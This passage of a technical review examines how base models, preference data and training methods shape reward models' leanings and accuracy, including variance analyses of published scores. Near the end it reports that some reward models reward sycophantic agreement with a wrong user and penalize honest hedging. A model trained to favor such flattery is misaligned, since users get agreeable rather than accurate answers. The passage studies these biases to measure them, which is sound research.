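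The amount of data affected the final gap, and the estimate of about 100,000 pairs is based on that effect. The source of the data made little difference. However, every run made two passes over its data, so larger datasets also meant more training, from about 1,600 steps for 13,000 pairs to 13,000 steps for 106,000. The Skywork run suggests that new pairs rather than extra steps changed the gap, since thousands of further steps on the same pairs had no effect on it.

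Each setting has one run per base, with a fixed random seed, so chance may have affected the size of the gap at any given quantity of data. The direction of the gap is less likely to be due to chance, because the base models' log probabilities already differed in the same direction.

### Two exceptions

The figure of 100,000 preference pairs applies to two particular bases. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with the same settings, and these leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based models. On the Skywork data, the lean didn't shrink during training and, if anything, grew. The Qwen-based and Llama-based models still differed after 106,000 pairs. A developer who used the Gemma result to decide how much data to collect would have collected too little for Qwen.

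The other exception is a pair of published reward models, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, which still differed widely after another team trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. These models keep the base's original language head, and Christian and colleagues think it conceivable that the models' training method also preserves the base's leanings. They call for more targeted experiments because both the data and the training method differ from those in their own runs.

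The "Love" and "Freedom" example also comes from this pair, so the best-known illustration of inheritance comes from a method designed to keep more of the base than ordinary reward training does.

### Evidence from language models

In concurrent work, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the assistants that preference training produces, rather than in reward models. For *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (also known as *Inside you are many wolves*), they trained language models for every combination of two bases (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. One dataset, UltraFeedback, has AI-generated labels and emphasizes following instructions and truthfulness. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has human labels and emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness.

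The test came from a psychology experiment on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it between one and five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to the answers to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

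The Qwen-based models gave more weight to information than the Llama-based ones under both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information for both bases, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on the listener's feelings. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the two bases did not converge. This pattern resembles the early narrowing and later plateau in the reward models.

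There was one exception under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The fitted model's parameter for the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project ended near 0.7 for every combination of base and dataset. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 8B, and this could help explain why they converged. Because ArmoRM produced the scores in every PPO run, the choice of dataset had limited influence in that half of the experiment.

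The other half used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which poses a more basic problem for the comparison with reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from almost always matching Republicans' majority answers to almost always matching Democrats', then trained the copies further on an even mixture of both sides' answers. Ordinary supervised training removed the leaning whatever the starting point, while DPO left the models close to where they started.

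The form of the loss would explain this. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward with an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), which compares the new model with its starting point. If the labels are split evenly between two answers, the loss is smallest when their rewards are equal. Equal rewards remove the leaning from a reward model, but in DPO they preserve it, because the odds between the two answers stay the same as in the starting model.

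Balanced data should therefore erase a reward model's inherited leaning on the kinds of pairs the data cover, but preserve that leaning in a language model trained with DPO. The persistence that Murthy and colleagues found under DPO is partly a result of the method itself. It is good evidence that the base matters to the finished assistant, but only weak evidence that reward models keep their inherited leanings despite contrary preference data.

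### Do one-word answers tell us enough?

Tests that use one-word responses may overstate how much a reward model's everyday judgment depends on its base. Developers use reward models to score paragraphs, and few preference pairs contain a one-word response. The preference data constrain scores least on such unfamiliar responses, so the base probably has more influence there than on ordinary answers.

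Christian and colleagues reply that the result held across 54 prompts and also appears with longer answers. The evidence on longer answers comes from their 2025 paper, which used an optimization method to find high-scoring sequences of several tokens. But they ran that search on only one Gemma-based model, so they could not compare Llama and Gemma on longer answers. The form of an answer also mattered a lot in that model. The best single token scored about 4.6, while "LIFE" with a bold marker and a period scored 9.4 and "LOVE" in bold scored 9.0.

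Malik and colleagues found that reward models favor responses from their own base. This is better evidence on this point because it shows that the base still affects scores when responses are full-length. However, the models could be favoring style, and the study did not measure agency, communion or any other value.

### Different tokenizers

Llama and Gemma divide text into tokens differently, so a difference in their token scores could reflect tokenization rather than values. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison requires care, and they compare only tokens that both vocabularies contain. Their analysis of the ten published models uses a fixed list of words, including words of several tokens. The reversal on negative prompts also counts against tokenization as the explanation, since a word's tokens are the same whether the prompt is about the best thing or the worst.

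The implicit reward is more exposed to differences in tokenization. Its top tokens for Llama include "Un", "Cur", "Har" and "Lib", presumably the beginnings of words such as "curiosity", "harmony" and "liberty". If one model produces a word whole and the other produces it in pieces, the ranking will show a difference between them. "Freedom" and "Love" are whole tokens in both vocabularies, so the main result is less vulnerable to this problem than the rest of the list.

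### Could low-rank training have protected the base?

LoRA restricts how far a model can move from its starting point, so full fine-tuning might have removed a difference between bases that remained after LoRA training. Christian and colleagues do not address this possibility, and the evidence from research on language models is mixed.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in 72 matched settings. Full fine-tuning did at least as well every time, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of its improvement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a less favorable result for LoRA, at the same rank of 32, when language models were trained on scores from AI judges. With full fine-tuning, three sources of scores led to results of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 on a test of 1,000 prompts, but with LoRA all three led to 0.295. The study suggests that the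 limit was LoRA's capacity, not the quality of the scores.

If reward models behave the same way, LoRA might also explain why it made little difference whether the pairs came from Skywork or Unified Feedback. The learning rate may have been too low as well. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, LoRA typically worked best at about 33 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models at 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate they used with LoRA to create the authority-loving Gemma. Repeating the Skywork runs with full fine-tuning, or with a higher learning rate, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the training method.

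### How many families?

The sample of base model families is small. Christian and colleagues chose Llama and Gemma because those families dominate the leaderboard, included Qwen as an exploratory extension, and say that a survey of other bases would be valuable.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the accuracy of reward models trained from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3 to 14 percent. So across many model families, the base affects how well a reward model predicts preferences. But accuracy scores don't establish whether two reward models favor the same values, so the survey cannot show how common the agency and communion split is.

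### Pretraining or instruction tuning?

All the controlled runs began from instruction-tuned models, although the paper's title attributes the biases to pretraining. Christian and colleagues answer that models with only pretraining already show the pattern in their log probabilities. This makes pretraining a likely origin, but instruction tuning could also have contributed a lot, since they did not train reward models from the pretrained-only versions.

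Instruction tuning the base model affects the reward model trained from it. A reward model that Ahrabian and colleagues trained from the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, compared with 83.2 for one trained from Meta's instruction-tuned version. On the safety questions, the score rose from 64.7 to 84.6. Much of what a reward model gets right about safety may therefore come from instruction tuning, which takes place between pretraining and reward training.

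Developers often include preference training in instruction tuning. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its Tulu 3 models on preference pairs after the supervised stage. A reward model built on such a model inherits a prior that comes partly from preference data the base model's developer chose. Training reward models on the same pairs, starting from the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of both Llama and Gemma, would show how much instruction tuning widens or narrows the gap.

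## How much of the difference between reward models comes from the base?

The base accounts for anywhere from almost none to most of the difference, depending on which judgments we compare. Across five similarly sized bases and two datasets that Malik and colleagues used, the base accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in overall accuracy but only 7 percent on factual questions. We calculated these shares from their published scores, as shown below, and they apply only to this set of models.

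### Five pretraining runs that differ only by chance

In an early experiment on this question, in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed. All five had the same design and used the same collection of web text. The seed determined each copy's initial parameters and which sample of the collection it was trained on.

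The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models. They did this at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. One set of reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts, and another judged an assistant's responses.

On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size they averaged 71.4 percent on summaries and 69.2 percent on assistant responses, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Differences appeared when the models had to choose the best of 16 newly generated responses. The figures below give the percentage of prompts on which two reward models chose the same response:

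| Task and model size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Assistant responses, 220 million | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Assistant responses, 770 million | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Assistant responses, 3 billion | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. Models choosing at random would do so 94 percent of the time.

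But much of this disagreement also occurs between models from the same pretraining run. The largest models judging assistant responses disagreed on 45 percent of prompts when only the fine-tuning seed differed, and on 56 percent when the pretraining run differed too. For the smallest models judging summaries, the figures were 31 and 55 percent. Training only one reward model per base would make all of this disagreement look like an effect of the base.

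Two models can also choose different responses that are almost equally good, so their scores give a better idea of how much the disagreement matters. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher on average than a randomly drawn summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 1.96 points higher, and models from different runs scored it 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model making the choice or to its pretraining run.

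Eisenstein and colleagues had their reward models rank a summarizing model's output at intervals during its reinforcement learning. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less than those from the same run.

All 25 models learned from the same preference data, so the experiment cannot compare the influence of the base with that of the data. It does show that random variation in pretraining is enough to change which responses a reward model selects.

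### What averaging several reward models can fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used each ensemble to choose the best of 64 summaries, then compared that summary with an ordinary one from the same language model.

At the largest size, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90.0 percent for an ensemble from five different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles from different runs were still significantly better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant responses.

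Ensembles failed when most of their members had the same bias. In the assistant's preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with any of three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble of all five, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. In the summarization task, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, but training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries.

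The source of the reward models' bias toward lists is hard to identify. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels did not favor them in any obvious way. The bias may come from pretraining, or the models may have learned it from some other feature of the preferred responses that lists share. Comparing the five models cannot show which explanation is right, because they had the same pretraining data, design and preference data.

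### What the 27 percent figure means

Across the ten published reward models described earlier, Christian and colleagues linked the choice of base to 27 percent of the variance in how the models' token rankings differed.

The figure comes from representational similarity analysis, a method neuroscientists use to compare patterns of similarity. One table lists Kendall's τ for each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, and τ is higher when two models rank the tokens more alike. A second table has a 1 for each pair that shares a base and a 0 for every other pair. Regressing the first table on the second gives R², the proportion of the variation in similarity that sharing a base can predict.

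Suppose we have four models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. The Gemma pair has a τ of 0.6 and the Llama pair 0.5, while the four mixed pairs have 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.55 for pairs that share a base, 0.40 for mixed pairs and 0.45 overall. The squared distances of the six values from 0.45 add up to 0.055. If we replace each value with its group's average, the squared distances add up to 0.030. R² is 0.030 / 0.055, or about 55 percent.

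The base explains 27 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs, which does not mean that 27 percent of a reward model's judgment comes from its base. If every τ were between 0.98 and 0.99, the base could explain all of the variation while hardly affecting any model's ranking.

To account for the other differences among the ten models, Christian and colleagues tested whether two models were more alike when they shared a base or a developer, or were close in size or in position on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted similarity by itself. In a regression with all four, leaderboard position accounted for almost all of the predictive power. The best-fitting regression kept only position, with a coefficient of 0.69, and the base, with a coefficient of 0.05.

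They concluded that the base matters even after controlling for leaderboard position. The evidence for this is weak, since the base only reached p < 0.10 in the full regression. But controlling for position may hide some of the base's influence, because models with similar positions usually had the same base, which may be one reason they performed similarly. The six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th, while the three large Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th.

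The regression may also have a technical problem, because it used a flattened table of correlations that might include each model's correlation with itself. Those ten correlations are always 1, and the measure of closeness in leaderboard position is also 1 for a model compared with itself, but at most 0.5 for any two different models. If the table included them, they would bias the result toward leaderboard position as an explanation.

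### Dividing up the scores of ten reward models

A crossed design, which trains a reward model for every combination of base and dataset, avoids many of these problems. Malik and colleagues published accuracy scores for such a set of models in *RewardBench 2*, but did not calculate how much of the variation came from the base and how much from the dataset. A two-way analysis of variance can do this, and a multitrait-multimethod design extends the same idea to several traits at once.

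The calculation below uses the five bases with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three of them are successive versions of Tulu 3 8B: the SFT version, a version trained further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and a final version trained with reinforcement learning (RL). These are the average scores over the benchmark's six tests:

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
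| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 65.10 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 64.00 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 63.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 69.95 |
| **Mean** | 64.22 | 66.58 | 65.40 |

The total variation in the ten scores is 71.38, the sum of their squared differences from the overall mean of 65.40.

To find the part that comes from the base, we do the same with the five base means. Their squared distances from 65.40 are 0.09, 1.96, 2.40, 1.69 and 20.70, which add up to 26.845 before rounding. Each mean stands for two reward models, so we double the sum to get 53.69.

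For the data, each column mean differs from 65.40 by 1.18 points. Squaring 1.18 gives 1.392, and multiplying that by the ten reward models gives 13.92.

The remaining 3.77 of the variation reflects differences between the models' actual scores and the scores they would have if the effects of base and data simply added up. For example, the Llama-based model trained on the Tulu data would score 69.95 − 1.18 = 68.77, but it scored 69.4. These differences can come from an interaction between base and data or from chance.

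Dividing by 71.38 gives 75 percent for the base, 20 percent for the data and 5 percent for the remainder. The same calculation for each of the six tests gives very different results:

| Test | Base | Data | Remainder | Change in score with Skywork instead of Tulu data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 75% | 20% | 5% | +2.4 |
| Factuality | 7% | 91% | 2% | −10.9 |
| Focus | 5% | 86% | 9% | +15.3 |
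| Safety | 37% | 60% | 3% | +6.8 |
| Math | 65% | 0% | 35% | −0.2 |
| Precise instructions | 64% | 2% | 34% | +1.0 |
| Ties | 83% | 3% | 14% | +2.3 |

The focus test checks whether a reward model prefers a relevant response to off-topic ones. The precise instructions test uses requests such as answering without the letter "u". The ties test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all the correct answers above the incorrect ones without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

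The base accounts for so much of the variation in the overall average partly because the data's effects on different tests cancel out. The Skywork data made reward models much better on focus and safety but much worse on factuality, so switching datasets changed the average by only 2.4 points. If we add up the variation on each of the six tests instead of averaging the scores first, the base accounts for about 35 percent, the data for 52 percent and the remainder for 12 percent.

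Data's share is zero on math because the two datasets led to the same accuracy on average, so it doesn't show that preference data teach a reward model nothing about math. The Skywork data raised the score of the Qwen-based model by 7.1 points but lowered that of the model based on Tulu 3 8B DPO by 5.5. Opposing effects like these are counted in the remainder.

### How much the shares depend on the choice of models

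With only ten reward models, a single base can change the result. Without Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base's share of the difference in overall average falls from 75 to 10 percent, and the data's share rises from 20 to 75 percent. If we keep all five bases and add the reward models trained on both datasets combined, the base accounts for 34 percent and the data for 54 percent, with 12 percent left over.

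Each score is also the best of several training runs, so it depends on how many the researchers tried. For Tulu 3 8B SFT with the Tulu data, nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes produced average scores from 49.8 to 63.5. The ten scores in the calculation span a narrower range, from 62.0 to 70.5. The researchers did most of their early tuning on this base, so it had more chances to produce a good run.

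Separating interaction from chance would require several runs of each combination with the same settings. The paper lists two pairs of runs with identical settings, and their average scores differ by 0.9 points in one pair and 1.0 in the other. The remainder of 3.77 has four degrees of freedom, so it corresponds to a typical deviation of about 1 point (the square root of 3.77/4), which chance alone could explain.

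On math, the remainder corresponds to 3.6 points, which is also the standard error of a score of 63 percent on a 183-question test. Comparisons between the models are more precise than that because they all answered the same questions, but the interaction on math is still uncertain.

The evidence for an interaction is stronger on the focus test, which has 495 questions. There the remainder corresponds to 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. The Skywork data raised the score of the model based on Tulu 3 8B SFT by 22.4 points, but raised the Qwen-based model's score by only 7.4.

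Comparing accuracy also misses some disagreement between models. Two reward models that each get 60 percent of questions right would count as identical in the analysis, even though they could give different verdicts on up to 80 percent of the questions.

### Pretraining or later tuning?

The five bases come from only two pretrained models. The three Tulu versions and Meta's own instruction-tuned version all derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen has a separate origin. The base's share of the variation can therefore be divided further.

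For the overall average, the base's part was 53.69. The difference between Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the three Tulu versions accounts for 47.6 (89 percent) of this. These four bases have the same pretraining, so that difference must come from later tuning. The difference between Qwen and the four Llama-derived bases accounts for another 8 percent, and differences among the Tulu versions account for the rest. On math, the difference between Qwen and the Llama-derived bases accounts for 64 percent of the base's part.

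Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from pretrained-only versions of Llama and Qwen, using both datasets combined. Comparing these with the reward models built on instruction-tuned versions shows more directly when the differences arise:

| Test | Llama, pretrained only | Qwen, pretrained only | Llama, instruction-tuned | Qwen, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 64.9 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
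| Factuality | 72.0 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Focus | 83.2 | 80.8 | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Math | 61.2 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Precise instructions | 36.2 | 36.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Ties | 54.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 | 87.6 |

Most of Qwen's advantage over Llama on math already exists after pretraining. The gap is 7.1 points between the pretrained-only versions and 9.9 points between the instruction-tuned ones. Meta's tuning improved the Llama-based model's score by only half a point.

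The difference on safety comes from instruction tuning instead. Reward models built on the two pretrained-only versions scored almost the same, but Meta's tuning raised the score by 6.9 points and Alibaba's lowered it by 3.3. A developer who saw only the instruction-tuned versions might wrongly attribute the resulting 9.8-point gap to pretraining.

Tuning improved the Llama-based model's overall average by 7.9 points and the Qwen-based model's by 5.1. Both gains are larger than the 3.3-point gap between the two pretrained-only versions.

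### Favoring text from their own base

Another way the base matters is that reward models slightly favor responses from their own base, as described earlier. Other researchers had already found the same tendency in language models used as judges.

A high rank alone does not show that a reward model leans toward a language model, because some language models write better responses. Malik and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with one another. Qwen-based reward models lean toward Qwen only if they rank its responses higher than Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models do.

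Preference data could produce the same pattern. The Tulu data contain responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, and reward models trained on these data ranked Tulu responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did. The pattern also appears among reward models with the same training data, so both the base and the data contributed to the preference for Tulu responses.

The study did not establish why the base has this effect. A language model gives high probability to the kind of text it writes, and those probabilities may partly carry over into the reward. Similarly, Christian and colleagues found that most of their ten reward models scored single words higher if they were common, and the researchers suspect this effect is left over from pretraining.

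### A better score can make a worse teacher

Swapping the base can also change how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning, and accuracy does not predict the direction. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same assistant, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. The following reward models all had the same learning rate and made one pass over their data:

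| Reward model's base | Preference data | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, first run | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, second run | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The last two columns give average scores on two different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

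Replacing the base raised the reward model's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the trained assistant's score by about 3.5. Replacing the data raised accuracy by about 6 points and lowered the assistant's score by about 1.4. With both datasets combined, the base had an even larger effect. The assistant scored 60.4 when trained with a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, but only 54.5 and 55.8 with two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, barely above its starting score.

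The Llama-based models did well at choosing among finished responses but poorly at guiding the training of an assistant with a different tuning history, even though both bases descend from the same pretrained Llama. Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained with a weaker KL penalty, but they did not identify the mechanism.

They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base instead of using the published model directly. The reward model and the assistant then start from the same base and may share its leanings.

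## Is the inherited part wrong and the learned part right?

A reward model cannot work without its inherited prior. Preference labels contain far too little information for a network to learn English, arithmetic or the capital of Australia from them. If a reward model scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" when the question is Australia's capital, that knowledge almost certainly came from the base. The network mainly learns from the preference data which of the things it already represents should raise the score.

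Some researchers argue that a language model contains a usable reward before anyone collects preference data. Others have found that training reward models on preference data introduces errors that no labeler intended.

### A reward inside the language model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive an "endogenous reward" from a language model's own outputs. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior.

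The argument treats writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Let Q(s, a) be the value of writing token a in state s, including the rewards of everything the expert will write afterward. The argument assumes that the expert usually picks high-value tokens but sometimes picks others:

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/α) / (sum of e^(Q(s, a′)/α) over all tokens a′),

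where α sets how random the choices are. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for the Q that makes the expert's text as probable as possible.

Pretraining solves the same problem, with the training text in place of the expert's. A language model uses this formula to turn its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities, so the logits can serve as Q.

The last step is to recover the reward. Because Q includes future rewards, we subtract the value V of the next state s′:

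r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α · log(sum of e^(Q(s, a)/α) over all tokens a).

The formula for π implies that Q(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s), so

r(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we add up the rewards of all the tokens in a response, the V of each state cancels against the V of the next, and only the value of the prompt remains:

r(x, y) = α · log π(y | x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, like the constant C(x), so it does not affect the ranking. The endogenous reward therefore ranks responses by how likely the language model is to write them. If the model is four times as likely to write the polite email as the curt one, the Bradley-Terry formula with α = 1 gives the polite email an 80 percent chance of being preferred.

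This reward explains the training text, but it measures quality only if that text is a near-optimal demonstration of what users want. That is fairly plausible for the selected answers in instruction tuning, but much less so for web pages, where a popular misconception can be more common than the truth.

Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward's preferences are close to the true ones if the language model is close enough to an optimal expert. The guarantee is weak for long responses. For a 500-token response with α = 1, it is informative only if the model's probability for every token, in every context, is within about 0.4 percent of the expert's.

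### How well it works

On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the endogenous reward of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 70.2 percent accuracy. The best of four models trained on preference data, a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 70.1. The endogenous reward scored much higher on chat (84.7 to 69.5) but lower on math (56.7 to 60.6) and safety (91.2 to 95.7). It also beat three methods that prompted the same Qwen model for a verdict, the best of which averaged 64.6.

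Because Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is instruction-tuned, possibly with preference data, the result does not show that pretraining alone produces such a good reward.

The score Li and colleagues tested also differs from the one they derived, because it gives later tokens less weight, down to 3 percent of the first token's. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens would carry about half the total weight. With unequal weights, the values of the intermediate states no longer cancel, so the score is not simply the log probability of the response.

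Reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five math benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. This gain is weak evidence that the reward is accurate. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) cite studies in which replacing a reward model with crude metrics, or even noisy or random rewards, made little difference to the trained model.

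There is also a risk of amplifying the base's errors. Putting the derived reward into the formula for the best possible policy, with the same language model as the starting point, gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) / Z(x).

Training would make likely responses even more likely. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, a model that favors one answer over another by 60 to 40 would end up favoring it by about 5,000 to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify biases this way and suggest correcting this with occasional human feedback.

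Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, similarly criticize the endogenous reward for favoring likely text over logically sound text. To correct this, they sample several solutions, keep those that pass a final check, and reward reasoning that agrees with what the remaining solutions have in common. They report 8.5 to 14.2 percent better reasoning accuracy than with standard endogenous rewards.

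### Labels from the model itself

Other methods elicit judgments from a language model without assuming that more likely text is better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model and trains the model on them. The method matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced labels at checking math solutions, judging truthfulness and comparing responses.

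The researchers also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgments. The researchers generated labels for 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the data for a second one. The final reward model was 71.3 to 75.4 percent accurate, close to the accuracy of a model trained on human labels.

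For reasoning tasks, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes even simpler sources of reward, such as the model's confidence in its answer or the majority answer among several attempts.

Developers can also train a reward model further before using any labels. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained one on unlabeled data, then fine-tuned it on preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained reward models to measure how much two policies differ.

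These results are good evidence that much of what preference labels seem to teach is already in the language model. But elicited judgments can be coherent and still wrong. The researchers could tell that these were good because they had correct answers or human labels to compare them with.

### A formatting error that looked like learning

Preference data can also raise a reward model's measured accuracy without teaching it anything about what people value. LoRe, a method from 2025, adapts a finished reward model to individual users by giving each user a different mix of a few shared scoring rules. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) examined LoRe's released code in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* and found that it stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected responses as Python lists, so the rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets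 and quotation marks.

A model could get almost every pair right by detecting the brackets. Testing on held-out pairs did not expose the problem, because those pairs had the same flaw. Once the researchers formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, the original reward model's accuracy, so all of the apparent improvement had come from the formatting.

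The labelers had nothing to do with this cue, so it is not preference signal.

The corrected data do contain some preference signal. Eldagla and colleagues kept the original reward model's internal features fixed and fitted a single new scoring rule for all users. On PRISM, which has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the new rule predicted 63.3 percent of held-out choices, and the original reward model predicted 59.0 percent. On a second dataset, Community Alignment, the figures were 70.5 and 63.6 percent. Separate adjustments for individual users did not reliably improve on the shared rule.

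### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment to study which pairs a reward model gets right only because it was trained on them. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on different subsets of users, so that each pair was used to train 20 models but not the other five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models give to the person's choice, minus the average from the other five.

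They then looked for features that predict the scores. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned which language models people tend to like. On unseen pairs, the reward models did much worse when someone had preferred a response from a less popular language model.

In Community Alignment, an important predictor was whether the participant had at most a secondary education. Nearly all such participants came from a second wave of recruitment, and the reward models did worse on their choices unless those choices were in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artifact of how the dataset was built. But these participants may also have valued different things, in which case the models were memorizing real preferences that they did not learn from the rest of the data.

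On unseen pairs, the reward models also relied too much on length and compliance. They had to memorize cases in which people preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. Eldagla and colleagues found that in Community Alignment the response with more words won only 50.8 percent of the time, so those labels gave models little reason to favor length. The bias toward length could instead come from PRISM or from the base. Verhoeven and colleagues used only bases from the Llama family, so their experiment cannot show which.

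The scores are also noisy, because only five models were available to estimate how well each pair is predicted without having seen it.

### Biases that remain in current reward models

Lamparth and colleagues point out that some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because longer responses often contain more information. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated length from correctness by using grade-school math questions, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long.

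An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, chose the correct answer more often when that answer was long, while several newer reward models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models in the study also penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one stated without hedging higher.

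Three of the reward models came from the same Skywork training process but had different bases, and a fourth shared the Llama base but came from the Allen Institute for AI. This allows a rough comparison of base and training:

| Reward model | Base | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Match between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 0.18 |
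| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.27 |

The third column measures sycophancy, using only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The last column gives the rank correlation between whether the model scored the correct answer highest and which confidence level ("low", "medium" or "high") it scored highest.

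Among the 8B models, sycophancy differs more between developers (27.5 points) than between bases (7.1 points), while confidence differs more between bases (0.17) than between developers (0.08). Sycophancy may therefore depend more on the preference data, and the handling of confidence more on the base. This is weak evidence, because each row is a single finished model and the two developers' training methods differ in more than their data.

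### When another model also disagrees with the labelers

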